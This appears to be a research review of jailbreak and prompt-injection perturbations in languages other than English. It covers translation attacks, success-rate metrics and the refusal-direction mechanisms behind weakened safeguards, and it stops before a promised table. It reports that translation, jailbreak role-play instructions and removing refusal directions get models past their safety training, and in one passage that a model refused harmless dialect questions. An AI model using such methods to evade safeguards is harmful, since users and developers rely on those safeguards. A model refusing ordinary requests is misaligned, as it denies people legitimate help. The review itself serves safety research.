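# Text perturbations in jailbreak and prompt-injection attacks on language models in languages other than English

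## What a text perturbation is and how its success is measured

A text perturbation is a change to the text of a request that keeps its aim. For example, someone who wants a bread recipe can reword the request, misspell half the words, or have a character in a story ask for the recipe. A large language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, may respond differently to each version. Models process text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software library of 68 perturbations and explains how each can change a model's output, usually because the tokens change while a human reader still recognises the question.

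Attackers use perturbations to get past a model's safeguards. A model may answer an altered request that it would refuse in plain wording. Most research on the safety of these models concerns English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, and found English almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they used. Researchers also rarely studied a language other than English by itself. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Evidence from outside English therefore tends to cover many languages at once, with little close work on any of them.

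### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and safeguards

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards are meant to block. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input, often inside a document or web page, that make the model depart from what its developer or user asked.

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates them by the attacker's objective. A jailbreaker, usually the user, wants prohibited content, while an injector exploits the way an application joins trusted text to untrusted text. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak by its goal, which is forbidden content, and its target, which is the model's own safety training. They define an injection by its method, which is overriding the instructions of an application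 or user. By these definitions, an attack can be either one alone or both. A customer who gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has injected instructions but has not obtained anything dangerous. A user who coaxes forbidden content out of a model running without application instructions has only jailbroken it, because there was nothing to override. A user who overrides an application's instructions to get forbidden content has done both.

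An injection is direct when the attacker writes to the model as its user, and indirect when the attacker plants text in something the model will read later, such as an email, a retrieved document or the output of a software tool. In both cases the attacker can perturb the instruction, just as a jailbreaker can perturb a request.

The main safeguard inside the model is refusal training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to decline harmful requests, for example by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer. This is part of a wider process that researchers call safety alignment. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, points out that most alignment methods were developed around English and need large annotated datasets, which most of the world's languages lack.

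Filters outside the model screen requests before the model receives them (input filters) or replies before they reach the user (output filters). Damianakis and Psounis observe that detectors often classify only plain English text, while the model can also read encoded, reworded and translated text. A perturbation may therefore succeed by getting a request past the filter in a form the model can still read. An output filter is harder to avoid because it examines the reply, so altering the request helps only if the reply changes too. Developers have built some filters for particular regions. Lemofouet and colleagues describe SEALGuard, for nine languages including those of Southeast Asia, and LionGuard 2, for the mixed English of Singapore.

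Results depend heavily on which safeguards were switched on. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) designed the test in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* to run on either a bare model or a larger system with filters, and they expect the filtered systems to resist better. Academic experiments often use models that anyone can download and run without filters. The success rates in these experiments reflect the models' refusal training, and a commercial product built on the same model could resist attacks better.

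### Models, languages and resource levels

Tests in languages other than English involve two kinds of model. One is built for a single language, either from scratch or by further training an existing model on text in that language. The other is multilingual, so speakers of Polish or Swahili can type in their own language. Safeguards can be weak in both, for different reasons. Further training can weaken the original model's safety behaviour. Lemofouet and colleagues cite an experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on new or invented languages made a model less safe even though the training data were harmless.

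A multilingual model may handle more languages than its safety training covers well. In 2025, Yong and colleagues identified 24 top models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, whose developers had published a report. Of these, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 had reports that described safety training and adversarial testing across languages. Developers may do such work without reporting it.

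A language's resource level is the amount of text available in it for training models, usually graded high, medium or low. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tests ten languages, grading English, Chinese, Spanish and German as high-resource, Turkish, Arabic and Korean as medium, and Bengali, Swahili and Telugu as low. The grade is a poor guide to the number of speakers, since Bengali has more than 200 million. It also only approximates how well a particular model handles the language, which is what matters in an experiment. A model built for Telugu may handle it far better than the grade suggests.

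### Four kinds of change

Perturbations fall into four kinds, depending on what the attacker changes. An example of a plain request is "Give me a recipe for a simple loaf of bread."

A semantic change keeps the aim of the request but changes its wording or details. "How do I turn flour, water, salt and yeast into something I can slice?" shares almost no words with the original request. Asking how to make the flatbread that people in the user's town eat replaces the generic loaf with a local bread.

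A formatting change keeps the wording but alters the characters, spelling, script, layout or required output format. A request for a bread recipe might be written as "GIVE ME A RECIPIE FOR A SIMPEL LOAF OF BRED", or with a line break after every word, or with an instruction to return the recipe as a table. Languages written in several scripts allow more of these changes. A Hindi speaker asking how to make roti can write "roti banane ki vidhi batao" in Latin letters instead of Devanagari. Transliteration is writing a language in a script other than its usual one, and romanisation is transliteration into Latin letters.

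A contextual change alters the text around a request but not the request itself. The user might put two Portuguese paragraphs about the weather before the request, or make it only after several turns of conversation about types of flour.

A scenario-based change puts the request in a fictional situation or adds a social appeal. The user might ask the model to play a village baker explaining the trade to an apprentice, or claim to be a cookery teacher whose class starts in ten minutes.

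Translating the whole request is separate from these four. In a study of Swahili, every request is already in Swahili, so the unperturbed Swahili request is the baseline, and a perturbation's effect is what it adds to that baseline. Studies that translate an English request and perturb it in the same step cannot separate the two effects unless they also test the plain translation.

A perturbation must also keep the aim of the request, and researchers have to check that it does. Tran asked a language model to judge whether 313 pairs of original and altered text still meant the same. Changes of layout, padding and surface conventions such as quotation marks always passed. Word-level edits, which include typos and synonyms, passed 74% of the time. The texts came from only six original inputs, so these figures are more useful as an example of the method than as general estimates. Still, the failures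 among word-level edits are a warning for work in other languages, where the experimenter may not be able to read the altered text.

### Where the borders run

The boundaries between the kinds are partly a matter of convention, and published classifications put them in different places.

This report treats code-switching, which means mixing two or more languages in one text, as a contextual change. In "Dame una recipe for pan casero", which asks for a home-made bread recipe in a mix of Spanish and English, each word keeps its normal spelling and script, but the language of the words around it changes. This is more like setting a request among foreign sentences than misspelling it. Code-switching could also count as formatting, since the meaning stays the same word for word. Damianakis and Psounis take roughly this view, grouping language switching with altered characters and encoded text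 as obfuscation because all of these change the form of an instruction while keeping its meaning. A Hindi–English message typed entirely in Latin letters combines a contextual change with a formatting change.

Persuasion is harder to classify. A user might write, "Please help, my grandmother turns ninety tomorrow and I promised her home-made bread." The wording is new, which suggests a semantic change. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrite requests in eleven styles, such as fearful, flattering and compassionate, and treat style as a surface feature, separate from both paraphrase and giving the model a persona. Tran classifies both urgency and personas as context, since the words go in front of the request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses "semantic" for any fluent attack whose harmful content cannot be removed as a short string, so it includes role-play and hypothetical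 stories.

Damianakis and Psounis separate persuasion, which supplies a reason to comply, from scenarios, which change the world or role in which the model judges the request. They concede that merging the two would also make sense, though it would lose that distinction. This report merges them and counts persuasion as scenario-based because an appeal to authority, urgency or distress, unlike a change of synonyms, tells the model something about who is asking and why. Tone that gives no explicit reason is a grey area. A merely polite rewording, for example, counts as scenario-based only in so far as the politeness works as an appeal.

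Because of these disagreements, category labels are not enough to compare success rates across papers without checking which prompts were counted. A success rate for "semantic" attacks in *Breaking the Assumptions* includes prompts that this report classes as scenario-based, and a rate for "context" in Tran's scheme would include some of them too.

Real attacks also mix different kinds of technique. Damianakis and Psounis sorted 4,663 injection templates from thirteen benchmarks into six classes of their own. The median template used two classes and three techniques, and only 38.3% of templates stayed within one class. English is overrepresented in their collection. Maple and colleagues handle mixtures by assigning each attack to a single category according to its dominant mechanism. That makes totals easy to add up, but it attributes an attack's whole effect to one mechanism. To measure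 what romanisation contributes to an attack that also tells a story, an experimenter has to test the story without romanisation too.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate. In the simplest case, this is the number of harmful test requests that a study counts as having got past the safeguards, divided by the total number of harmful test requests. A person or another model judges whether each response is harmful. The rate therefore depends on which requests a study includes and what it counts as a success, and these choices matter most in languages that the model knows badly.

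Suppose a researcher sends a model 200 harmful requests in such a language. The model refuses 100, gives garbled or irrelevant replies to 60, and gives harmful answers to 40. If only harmful answers count as successes, the success rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%. If every reply that is not a refusal counts, the rate is 100 out of 200, or 50%. If the researcher leaves out the 60 requests that the model evidently failed to understand, and counts only harmful answers, the rate is 40 out of 140, or about 29%.

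Now suppose the same model refuses 150 of the requests in English, garbles 5 and answers 45 harmfully.

| Successes, and the total they are divided by | Poorly known language | English |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, out of all 200 requests | 20% | 22.5% |
| All replies that are not refusals, out of all 200 requests | 50% | 25% |
| Harmful answers, out of the requests the model understood | 29% | 23% |

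The three rates are close together in English because the model hardly ever misunderstands. They are far apart in the other language, which the model knows poorly, so the choice of rate determines which language looks safer. The other language looks slightly safer than English when measured by the share of all requests that get harmful answers, but twice as dangerous when measured by the share that are not refused.

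The share of all requests that get harmful answers comes closest to measuring what an attacker gains today. The share among requests the model understood indicates how well its refusal training works once it grasps the question. This second rate also gives some idea of what might happen if a later model learned the language better while its safeguards stayed the same. It needs careful interpretation, because a model may refuse a request it doesn't understand after recognizing one alarming word. Counting every non-refusal as a success is the hardest to justify outside English, because it includes nonsensical replies.

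An attack's measured success rate can vary widely with how success is counted. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and sent them to three models, for 150 request-model pairs. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when they checked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases, and in 62.7% according to a classifier trained on human preferences. When a larger model scored the replies for refusal, specificity and convincingness, the rate fell to 2.7%. The researchers then read the final replies from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 of the 50 merely translated the request back into English. They did not check the scoring model against human labels, so 2.7% can't be taken as the true rate either. The three models tested are also small, and two of them are old. Still,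 the attack ranked first of eight on two of these counts and last on the other, so its success rate is meaningless unless the counting method is also given.

Some researchers record failures of understanding separately. Atil and colleagues had their judge label each reply safe, unsafe or invalid, and reported the unsafe share, a choice they list among their limitations. On HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests, their rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with dividing by all 200 requests, including those that got invalid replies. But when they trained a filter to catch bad replies, they grouped invalid replies with unsafe ones as undesirable output. Both choices are defensible, but they would give different success rates for the same replies.

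Some of their results are hard to interpret because the invalid counts are missing. One attack rewrites each request as a formula in formal logic. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model, it raised the unsafe share from 11.5% to 80.0% in English but lowered it from 47.5% to 19.0% in Telugu. The model may have refused more of the Telugu formulas or failed to interpret them, and we can't tell which from the published rates. Atil and colleagues suggest that models interpret unusual requests better in languages in which they are proficient. But the pattern did not hold on AdvBench, a larger set of 520 requests, where the same attack raised the Telugu share from 51% to 78%.

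Perturbations make this problem worse because the model can misinterpret the altered text as well as the language. Heavy misspelling in a language that the model handles poorly may turn a harmful answer into gibberish, which lowers the success rate even though the safeguards blocked nothing. Maple and colleagues found that three of the five larger systems they tested gave fewer unsafe answers to the altered requests than to the plain ones. They say this could reflect genuine robustness or a failure to interpret the altered prompts.

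The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Many studies count a request as a success if any one of several tries gets through. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance per try, which becomes about 60% over 90 tries. Attacks that use several languages often benefit from these extra tries. An attacker who sends the same request in four languages and keeps the best result has had four tries, so a fair comparison would also give the English version four.

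A success rate also has to be compared with a baseline, because some plain requests succeed without any perturbation. Maple and colleagues put each request to a system in its plain form and again in one or more altered forms, and found unsafe responses in 11.08% of plain cases and 18.65% of altered ones. The attacks thus raised the rate by about 7.6 percentage points. For tests in languages other than English, it is useful to have baselines for the plain request in both English and the language under test. If plain Swahili requests already succeed 38% of the time, for example, a perturbation that raises the rate to 40% has achieved little.

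Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), criticise studies that use prompts that are not actually harmful and so count ordinary helpful replies as jailbreaks. Translation adds to this risk because a request can lose its harmful intent in the new language, and a model that answers the now harmless request has not failed. Lemofouet and colleagues mention this loss of intent as a known weakness of translated safety datasets.

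Averages across languages can hide the worst cases. Yong and colleagues recalculated one set of published harmlessness scores, where higher is safer. Vicuna averaged 69 over ten languages, but it scored 94 in English and 18 in Bengali.

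## Translation alone, and why refusals weaken in other languages

Plain translation is the baseline for judging every other change to the text of an attack outside English. Its success rate ranges from a few percent to over 90%, depending on the model, the language and how researchers count successes.

### The first measurements

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) reported the best-known figure in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They translated the 520 English requests in AdvBench into twelve languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the replies back into English. Human annotators labelled each reply as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear, and only engagement counted as a success. The success rate was 79% for low-resource languages and less than 1% for the original English.

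That 79% combines results from four languages. A request counted as a success if it got through in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani, which gave the attacker four tries at each request. Zulu, the most effective language by itself, succeeded on 53% of requests.

| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
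| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% |

If the four languages had succeeded independently, the combined rate would have been about 84%, so 79% is roughly what four tries at these rates should produce. But the extra tries don't explain the gap between resource levels, because Yong and colleagues also gave four tries to a group of high-resource languages (Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi), which reached only 11%, and to a medium-resource group, which reached 22%.

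GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests, yet it engaged with only 29%. Most of its other replies were unclear and of no use to an attacker. It often just named the language or translated the request back into English, and it sometimes mistook "script", meaning a computer program, for the script of a play. Excluding the unclear replies, the success rate for Hmong would be 86%, the highest of the four languages.

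Yong and colleagues attribute the weakness to mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. GPT-4 had learned enough Zulu to answer in it, but its refusal training apparently carried over less well. They acknowledge that their experiment shows how translation gets past the safeguards but not why.

### Accidental and deliberate attacks

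Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, distinguished between accidental and deliberate situations. In the accidental one, someone asks a harmful question in their own language. In the deliberate one, an attacker also adds a jailbreak instruction. For this instruction, the researchers copied a popular English role-play prompt from a public website. Native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages. Google Translate translated the replies into English, and GPT-4 then judged them.

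With translation alone, ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 4.3% of requests in high-resource languages, 11.3% in medium-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource languages. GPT-4's rates were 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. Both models stayed below 1% in English. Resource level only loosely predicted the rate for an individual language. ChatGPT's rate was 28.3% in Bengali but 7.9% in Swahili, the same as in Vietnamese, which counts as high-resource.

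Deng and colleagues' results mostly agree with those of Yong and colleagues where their tests overlap, although these rates look far lower overall. Both teams used the same version of GPT-4 and had five translated languages in common. In Bengali, Yong and colleagues measured 13.3% and Deng and colleagues 12.7%; in Arabic the rates were 3.7% and 3.5%. The largest difference was in Thai, at 10.4% and 5.1%. Deng and colleagues did not test Zulu or Scots Gaelic, where Yong and colleagues measured much higher rates.

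An attacker does not need to speak the language. When Deng and colleagues replaced the native speakers' translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose slightly, from 10.2% to 11.2%. They also tested SeaLLM-v2, a small model with further training in Southeast Asian languages. Its unsafe rate in Thai was 4.4%, compared with 18.1% for ChatGPT. In Swahili, which that training did not cover, its unsafe rate was 30.5%, and most of its other replies were irrelevant or incoherent. Training in a language can evidently make a model both more competent and safer in it.

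The added instruction had a much larger effect than translation. The table gives ChatGPT's unsafe rates in English and Swahili, with and without it.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.63% | 7.94% |
| Request with the English jailbreak instruction | 72.06% | 83.49% |

Once the instruction was added, moving from English to the nine other languages raised the average unsafe rate by only about 9 percentage points for ChatGPT and 12 for GPT-4. The pattern by resource level also disappeared for ChatGPT, whose unsafe rate was 82% in high-resource languages and 79% in low-resource ones. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeats the two situations with different requests and also reports that adding the instruction made the attack substantially more effective.

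### Translation tests on later models

More recent commercial models seem to resist plain translation better, although one comparison exaggerates the improvement. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven models from five companies in Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu (Zulu). They sent requests from Deng and colleagues' dataset as single messages, with no jailbreak instruction. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Attacks spread over several turns, which they tested separately, succeeded far more often.

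Marx and Dunaiski's comparison with earlier results gives no evidence that translation alone has become less effective since 2023, although they conclude that newer safeguards have made it so. They contrast their low rates with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues reported for ChatGPT in Swahili, but that rate was measured with the English jailbreak instruction attached. The matching rate for translation alone is 7.94%. DeepSeek's 13.0% is higher than that, and the other models' rates of 10% or less may not be much lower.

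The results for Zulu are better evidence of a decline. Yong and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-4 for 53% of their Zulu requests in 2023, while none of the seven later models exceeded 17.4%. The two experiments used different requests, but GPT-4's similar results on both sets in other languages suggest that the requests don't explain the whole difference. The models and the methods of choosing translations also differed, so the size of any improvement is uncertain.

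The later test was also small. Marx and Dunaiski kept only requests whose back-translations into English scored more than one standard deviation above the average on three measures of similarity to the original. That left 47 requests, so 17.4% represents about eight harmful replies. Language had a statistically significant effect on whether replies were harmful, harmless or unrelated to the request, but the effect was no longer significant when they compared harmful replies with all others (p = 0.089). A small test can miss a real difference, though, and every model gave harmful replies least often in English.

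*TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, reports a similar pattern. Switching from English to an African language raised the attack success rate for some models and left it unchanged or lowered it for others. The switch more consistently led to a sharp rise in replies that neither answered the harmful request nor refused it. GPT-5.2 produced fewer of these replies and fewer harmful ones than the older GPT-4o, so better understanding of a language did not weaken safety.

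Models that anyone can download remain much weaker. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three such models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so their remaining refusals were still fairly selective.

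*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports even larger differences within a single model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These figures, like those of Aziz and colleagues, do not separate harmful answers from garbled replies.

Such high baselines leave little room for a perturbation to add anything. One remedy is to measure how much of the remaining room a change uses up, as Ivanova does for experiments on the model's internals:

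share of room used = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 90% to 95% covers half of the remaining distance to 100%, while a rise from 10% to 15% covers about 6% of it. Measuring rises this way can also help when comparing a perturbation's effect across languages, if the plain translation rates are reported alongside.

### The refusal direction

The success rates show that refusals weaken, but explaining why requires looking at the model's activations, the lists of several thousand numbers that each layer produces for every token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A refusal direction is a direction in this space along which requests the model refuses differ from requests it answers.

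Researchers compute it as a difference of means. They give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at the same layer and token position, average each set, and subtract:

refusal direction = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

They do this at many layers and several token positions, then keep the direction whose removal reduces refusals most.

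As a toy example, suppose each request is represented by two numbers instead of thousands. Harmful requests average (4, 5) and harmless ones average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one. A request's score along this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second, so the average harmful request scores 6.4 and the average harmless one scores 1.4. If the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 5, it will refuse a typical harmful request and answer a typical harmless one.

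*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) showed that this direction causally affects whether models refuse. Removing it from the activations, so that every request scored zero, made models largely stop refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A chat user cannot edit activations directly, but can choose words that happen to produce a low score.

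Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a refusal direction computed from one language works in others. They translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages and computed the direction from the English requests. Removing it made models comply with many more harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked almost as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in nearly all the languages. Adding the English direction made models comply less. In Gemma-2-9B, compliance fell to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

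Ivanova's replication found limits to this transfer. Removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English from 5% to 93%. Removing the Bashkir direction raised it only to 6%, and did not raise compliance even in Bashkir. A model that hardly ever refuses in a language may not provide a usable refusal direction in that language. Adding the English direction still lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Ivanova tested one model on machine translations, which she checked herself using Russian and a background in Turkish and Farsi.

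If languages share a refusal direction, something else must explain why translation works as a jailbreak. Wang and colleagues propose that models separate harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly outside English, so more harmful requests fail to trigger a refusal. They measured the separation with silhouette scores, which approach 1 when two groups form tight clusters far apart and fall to around 0 when the groups overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.23 for Chinese.

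These scores are correlational evidence and only partly fit the explanation. Yoruba scored 0.32 in the same model, better than German, yet Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba requests formed compact clusters that were still too close together. The silhouette score alone evidently cannot predict which languages are vulnerable.

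### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A refusal score could be low because the model fails to recognize that a request is harmful, or because it recognizes the harm but still doesn't refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that recognizing harm and refusing are different processes.

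They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting markers that the chat software adds after it. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request still resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the markers they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. The model therefore seems to represent harmfulness mainly at the first position and the decision to refuse mainly at the second. Leaving out the markers also reduced Llama 3's refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

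To test whether the difference was causal, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. They then asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless request, such as one for a bread recipe, the correct answer is "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the models' answer to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", which is also a typical way to begin a refusal.

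Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, whereas persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered both. They did not compare languages, but researchers could use their distinction to investigate which signal translation weakens.

### A weak signal or a missing one

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, studied this question in 18 languages across four resource tiers. They paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar length and structure, then translated both. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. They also measured attack success for several kinds of perturbation, but most of their activation analysis covers standard translation.

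Their main tool was a probe, a simple classifier for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones using only the model's activations. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In the third tier, which includes Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the probes scored at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards, but the models still answered many harmful requests. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the harm signal was present but too weak along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In the toy example, a translated request at (2, 3) would score 3.6, well above the average for harmless requests but below the threshold of 5.

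Among the lowest-resource languages, by contrast, the probes for Yoruba and Zulu approached chance in the later layers, which suggests that the harm signal itself had collapsed. In Guarani, harmful and harmless activations overlapped almost completely at every layer. The gap between harmful and harmless requests along the main refusal direction was also close to zero in the lowest tier. It was close to zero for Swahili too, but the Swahili probes worked, so the harm signal may have pointed largely in a direction that doesn't trigger refusals.

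Ifebi and colleagues measured the angles between the set of directions that represent harmfulness in English and the corresponding sets in other languages. An angle of 0° means that two sets coincide, and 90° means that they have nothing in common. The angles were between 40° and 65° for the high-resource languages and between 85° and 90° for the lowest-resource tier. A harm signal at nearly 90° to the English one would do little to trigger a refusal mechanism that responds mainly to the English pattern.

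All of this evidence is correlational. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, and Ifebi and colleagues did not strengthen the harm signal to see whether refusals returned. One of their measurements also complicates the explanation, because languages with stronger harm signals had weaker refusal signals in Aya and Llama (correlations of −0.79 and −0.68) but stronger ones in Qwen (+0.53). If a strong harm signal reliably produced refusals, the correlation should have been positive in all three models.

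Aziz and colleagues provide causal evidence for part of the weak-signal explanation. They computed a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in other languages. Harmful requests in low-resource languages still scored higher than harmless ones, but their scores had shifted downwards. When they added the direction to the activations, many refusals returned, and lower-resource languages needed a larger addition. The refusal mechanism therefore still works in these languages when the signal is strong enough. This does not prove that the low scores caused the original failures, since a large enough addition can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

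The two studies partly disagree about the lowest-resource languages. In Aziz and colleagues' test, even the weakest languages scored far above chance, and most had an AUC above 0.85. Their six low-resource languages included Yoruba, where Ifebi and colleagues saw the signal collapse. The choice of layer may partly explain the difference, since Aziz and colleagues measured at a middle layer, while the collapse in *Minionese* appeared in later ones. The choice of harmless requests may also matter. Aziz and colleagues used general instructions, which differ from harmful requests in topic and style as well as harm, so the two are easier to tell apart than the closely matched pairs in *Minionese*.

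The evidence for a weak signal in mid-resource languages is stronger than the evidence for a missing signal in the lowest-resource ones. The evidence for both explanations comes from small downloadable models. Outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of closed models such as GPT-4, so it is unknown whether translation gets past their safeguards in the same way.

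## Semantic changes: rewording the request and changing its local details

If only the wording or register of a request changes, we can check that its aim is the same by asking whether one answer would satisfy both versions. Changes to local details are harder to check. Someone who asks how to bake their town's flatbread needs a different recipe from someone who asks how to bake a loaf, so the two requests share an aim only if we describe it more broadly, as learning to bake everyday bread.

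### Paraphrase, translationese and local adaptation

A paraphrase rewords the request in the same language. The attacker may swap synonyms, restructure sentences, or move the request into a dialect or a literary register such as verse. In an extreme case, Atil and colleagues rewrote requests as logical formulas. Moving a request from standard Arabic into Egyptian dialect would change the word for bread from "khubz" to "aish", which also means "life". A safeguard trained mainly on English examples would have to connect an unfamiliar and perhaps ambiguous word with an aim that its training examples expressed in other words.

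Translationese is text with the marks of machine translation. Ifebi and colleagues produce it by translating an English request into the target language, back into English, and into the target language again. Plain translation stops after the first step, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the extra steps. "Knead" might become "press", and "loaf" might become "bun". The safeguard then has to identify the request's aim from words no native speaker would choose, and each extra step may also remove that aim altogether. Ordinary translated test sets also contain some translationese, so a safeguard that does well on them may do worse on text people actually write.

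Local adaptation replaces the institutions, places, laws and customs in a request with those of another society. This tests a model's knowledge of the world as well as its grasp of the language. A model may understand every other word in a question about songpyeon without knowing that songpyeon is a Korean rice cake. In a harmful request, the unfamiliar name might belong to an extremist group or a local type of fraud. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) argues that recognising such harms depends on the breadth of a model's knowledge, which safety training in English can't supply. If this is right, local details should make harmful requests harder to recognise even in English.

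### Rewording and dialect

Neuwinger and colleagues built MSafeTemp, a dataset that varies the wording and details of requests separately. They used a language model to replace the words that made each English request harmful with labelled blanks, translate the rest of the sentence, and fill the blanks again in the new language. For example, the harmless question "How do I bake bread in a gas oven?" would become "How do I bake [food] in [appliance]?" They also added two paraphrases of each sentence pattern.

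Paraphrasing made attacks more successful on only one of the two sets of requests that Neuwinger and colleagues used. On WildGuardMix, where many requests already have a deceptive framing, the paraphrases succeeded more often than the main wording against all seven models, by up to 3.7 percentage points. On HarmBench, which consists of short direct requests, they did not. The researchers suggest that paraphrasing a direct request mostly repeats it, while paraphrasing a framed request also changes the framing. If so, part of the gain on WildGuardMix comes from a change of scenario.

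The words used to fill the blanks also affected whether an attack worked. Between 60% and 100% of unsafe answers came from patterns that succeeded with some fillings and failed with others. Testing only one filling per pattern missed about half of the vulnerable patterns. A study that tries one version of each request will therefore underestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds, although some of that attacker's success may come from making more attempts rather than from changing the wording.

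Dialect has no consistent effect on attack success. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, wrote 8,270 harmful requests in standard Arabic and in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan varieties. The safest models in standard Arabic were mostly the safest in dialect too, but a model's attack success rate in standard Arabic did not predict whether dialect would raise or lower it, or by how much. Averages also hid changes in particular kinds of harm, which Abdelnasser and colleagues find by subtracting a model's overall change from its change in one category. If dialect raises the success rate by 2 points overall and by 10 points for privacy violations, the deviation for privacy is 8 points.

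*ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) found that seven models gave unsafe replies to between 0.2% and 4.6% of 500 harmful requests in dialectal Arabic. Fanar, a model specialised in Arabic, did so for 1.0%. These rates don't show whether dialect made unsafe replies more likely, because that would require a comparison with the same requests in standard Arabic. The model that judged the replies disagreed with a human on 22% of a sample of 242, so small differences between models are unreliable.

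Unfamiliar wording can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Mizan* (2026), a test of Iraqi Arabic, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 6 of 50 harmless questions about the dialect, some as simple as what the word "khosh" means. The refusals contained no generated text, only a label for prohibited cyber content. The same model refused none of the standard Arabic questions, and no other model tested refused any. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) measures refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately because a model could appear safe in a dialect merely by refusing unfamiliar wording.

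### Translated and adapted requests in four languages

*Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026) compared plain translation with local adaptation in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. For each language, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 500 translated requests and 500 adapted ones from the same English originals, covering twelve categories of harm. For the adapted requests, experts on each culture collected local news, laws and online cases for Gemini to use, then reviewed its output. GPT-4.1 judged the replies of four downloadable models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

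The table gives the success rate for translated requests, followed by the rate for adapted ones.

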